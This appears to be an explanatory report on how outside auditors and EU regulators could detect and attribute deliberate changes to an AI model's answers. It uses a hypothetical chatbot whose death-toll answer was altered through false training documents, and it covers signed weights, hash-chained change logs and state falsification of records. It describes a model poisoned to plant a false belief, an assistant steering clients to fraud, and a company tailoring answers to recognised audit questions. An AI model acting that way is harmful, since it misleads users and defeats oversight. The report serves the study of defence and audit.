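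A company can let auditors test a model's internals without giving them a copy of its weights. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) uses the term "de facto white-box" for access that lets outsiders run any analysis on a model without copying it. An auditor can have the complete weights and still lack access to training records, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls "outside-the-box" access.

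The records that best explain an answer are often the hardest for outsiders to get. In a hypothetical case from Dehghantanha and Homayoun, a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The developer can trace this with high confidence to bad training examples. The firm, which has its own logs but not the weights, can show with medium confidence that one suspicious document did not cause it. The regulator can only show that the behaviour happened. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that even internal methods, such as comparing weights or probing activations, can suggest a cause but not prove it.

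### Who wanted the change

Proof that the company altered the toll doesn't prove that the government told it to. A ministry might have ordered the change, or the company's lawyers might have guessed what the ministry wanted. Or an engineer might have thought the volunteers' list was a hoax and changed the toll to 31 to correct it. The weights could be identical in all three cases, so no test of the model can distinguish them. Grok's "white genocide" answers raised the same problem.

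The best evidence would be an order that mentions Karveld and is dated before the change. The company's internal request for the documents might also include a reason or show that an official was copied. An engineer could testify about a phone call that left no written record. The auditor should then check whether the engineer knows unpublished details, such as the number of documents.

Auditors could also check other companies' models. If three competing chatbots in the country all switched to 31 in the same month, it's unlikely that three engineers each made the change independently. A shared instruction would explain the switch, but so would a shared source, such as a rewritten encyclopedia article.

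A general rule can have the same effect as an order. If the law bans content that harms the nation's image, the company may have acted without hearing from any official. In that case, the auditor can report that the change fits the rule and that the state is partly responsible for the pressure behind it, but not that the state chose the number 31.

### Who can demand access or records

Developers mostly decide what outside auditors may see, and *Frontier AI Auditing* describes access to internals, training data and source code as very limited. The EU's AI Act is the main exception, though it gives powers of access to officials, not independent auditors. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever those companies are based.

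*Article 53* of the Act, reproduced on a European Commission page, requires developers to document how they trained and tested a model and to publish a summary of the training content. Under *Article 91*, the Commission can demand this documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. If that isn't enough, or if a model may pose a systemic risk, *Article 92* lets the Commission evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

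The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies that this access can include the weights, the hosting infrastructure and everything the developer's own employees can reach. The developer can also be required to switch off logging of the Commission's tests, which would make it harder for the company to recognise questions about Karveld and prepare special answers. According to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), fines for giving misleading information or refusing access can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

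However, none of the duties in Article 53 requires a model's answers to be accurate. The European Commission would have to argue that the developer's documentation was incomplete, or that the answers formed part of a systemic risk. Its *General FAQ* presumes such a risk for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations and mentions harm to fundamental rights or society. One false death toll would hardly qualify, though a model that misstated thousands of contested facts to millions of Europeans might pose such a risk.

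The law also has a gap for altered copies. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. The guidelines expect a general-purpose model to have taken roughly 10²³ operations or more to train, and a third of that is about 2,000 times the 1.7 × 10¹⁹ operations estimated earlier for training a 70-billion-weight model on 40,000 false documents. A company could therefore change the Karveld toll in an open-weight model and release it without having to document the change. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency warns of a related gap, that Europeans may use chatbots without knowing they are built on Chinese models.

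The Commission has begun to use its powers. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the questions covered security, copyright and the access that developers give to outside evaluators. Many developers had published only thin training summaries, or none. The AI Office has also opened a whistleblower channel, which an engineer who knows of an order could use. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) notes that the office may lack the staff for detailed investigations.

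Government evaluators elsewhere can test any open-weight model without the developer's help, as CAISI did when it scored Kimi K2 Thinking on party talking points. But they choose which topics to test, and the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers a later model from the same company, deals only with hacking. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, lists an agreement for CAISI to support evaluations when the US government buys AI. Federal agencies can also ask vendors about changes made for foreign governments.

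Private buyers have fewer rights. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can choose to sign, companies that build on a model can ask for information they need to understand its capabilities and limitations, and should normally get it within 14 days. The code's documentation form also has entries for the training steps, the reasons for key design choices and evidence that a copy of the model is authentic, but these are only for authorities. A large customer could still require all three in a contract, along with notice before the model changes.

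### What signed weights would prove

One proof of authenticity is a hash, a short number calculated from a file. Changing even one weight will almost certainly change the hash. A developer can sign the hash with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed it. *Sentry* (2025) describes Sigstore, a system that also records signatures in a public log. Some companies, including Nvidia, already sign their models, according to a source listed in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026).

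If a reseller had changed the Karveld toll in a copy of the model, the auditor would see that the signature no longer matched, but if the developer had changed it before signing, the signature would be valid. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) makes this point about its own prototype, which ties a running model to a verified file but doesn't capture why the model behaves as it does. A signature on a published file also doesn't prove that the company's website runs that file. Compressing a model for everyday use changes its hash, so even an honest company's website may not match the published file.

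### What change logs would prove

A change log can record how the developer made the model. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes one in which each entry lists the documents used in a training step, the test results and a commitment to the new weights, which works like a hash. The log links the entries in a chain:

h₀ = C₀, hₜ = SHA-256(hₜ₋₁ ‖ entryₜ)

C₀ is the commitment to the starting weights, SHA-256 is a standard hash function, and ‖ joins the two texts. Each hash depends on the one before it, so if the company deleted entry 4,812, where the Karveld documents first appear, every later hash would change.

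The auditor can detect a deletion only by comparing the chain with a final hash saved beforehand. Without that hash, the company could recalculate the chain and present a consistent forgery. *Atlas* (2025) describes a system that sends signed records of data and weight changes to a transparency log, which outsiders can check. The LSRI paper suggests adding hashes of the training data before training starts.

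A log also has to match what the developer did. One approach, Proof-of-Learning, saves the model at intervals and has a checker repeat parts of the training. But *SciCheck* (2026) notes that later research has found ways to produce false logs that pass this check with less computation than honest training. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) combines quick tests of a model's behaviour with occasional repeats of training steps. This method can also show whether a given document was in the training data, so an auditor could check for both the volunteers' list and the ministry's report. Liu and Sharma tested it on models with up to 2 billion weights, far smaller than a leading chatbot.

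### When the state controls the records

A serious objection to all these records is that a government able to order a false death toll can also order a false log. It could make the company hand over its signing keys, list the Karveld documents as ordinary news, or keep a clean log for a model that nobody uses. Cryptography can show that a record is unchanged, but not that it was true when it was written. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) similarly calls checks on training "hollow" without credible claims about the data.

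Records are more useful if they leave the government's control before it has a reason to falsify them. If foreign universities had stored the hashes and weights of the version that gave the toll as more than 200, the government could not later alter those copies. They would preserve evidence that the answer changed, but not of who asked for the change. A government that planned from the beginning to control the model could falsify even the first record.

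The auditor should also give more weight to records that harm the company than to records that help it. A clean log from a company under government pressure is weak evidence that nothing happened. An entry showing that the ministry supplied the false documents is much stronger evidence, because neither the company nor the ministry had an obvious reason to invent it. A rival government would have a reason, so if the entry came through one, the auditor would need to check it against the hashes stored abroad or the testimony of the engineer who made the change.
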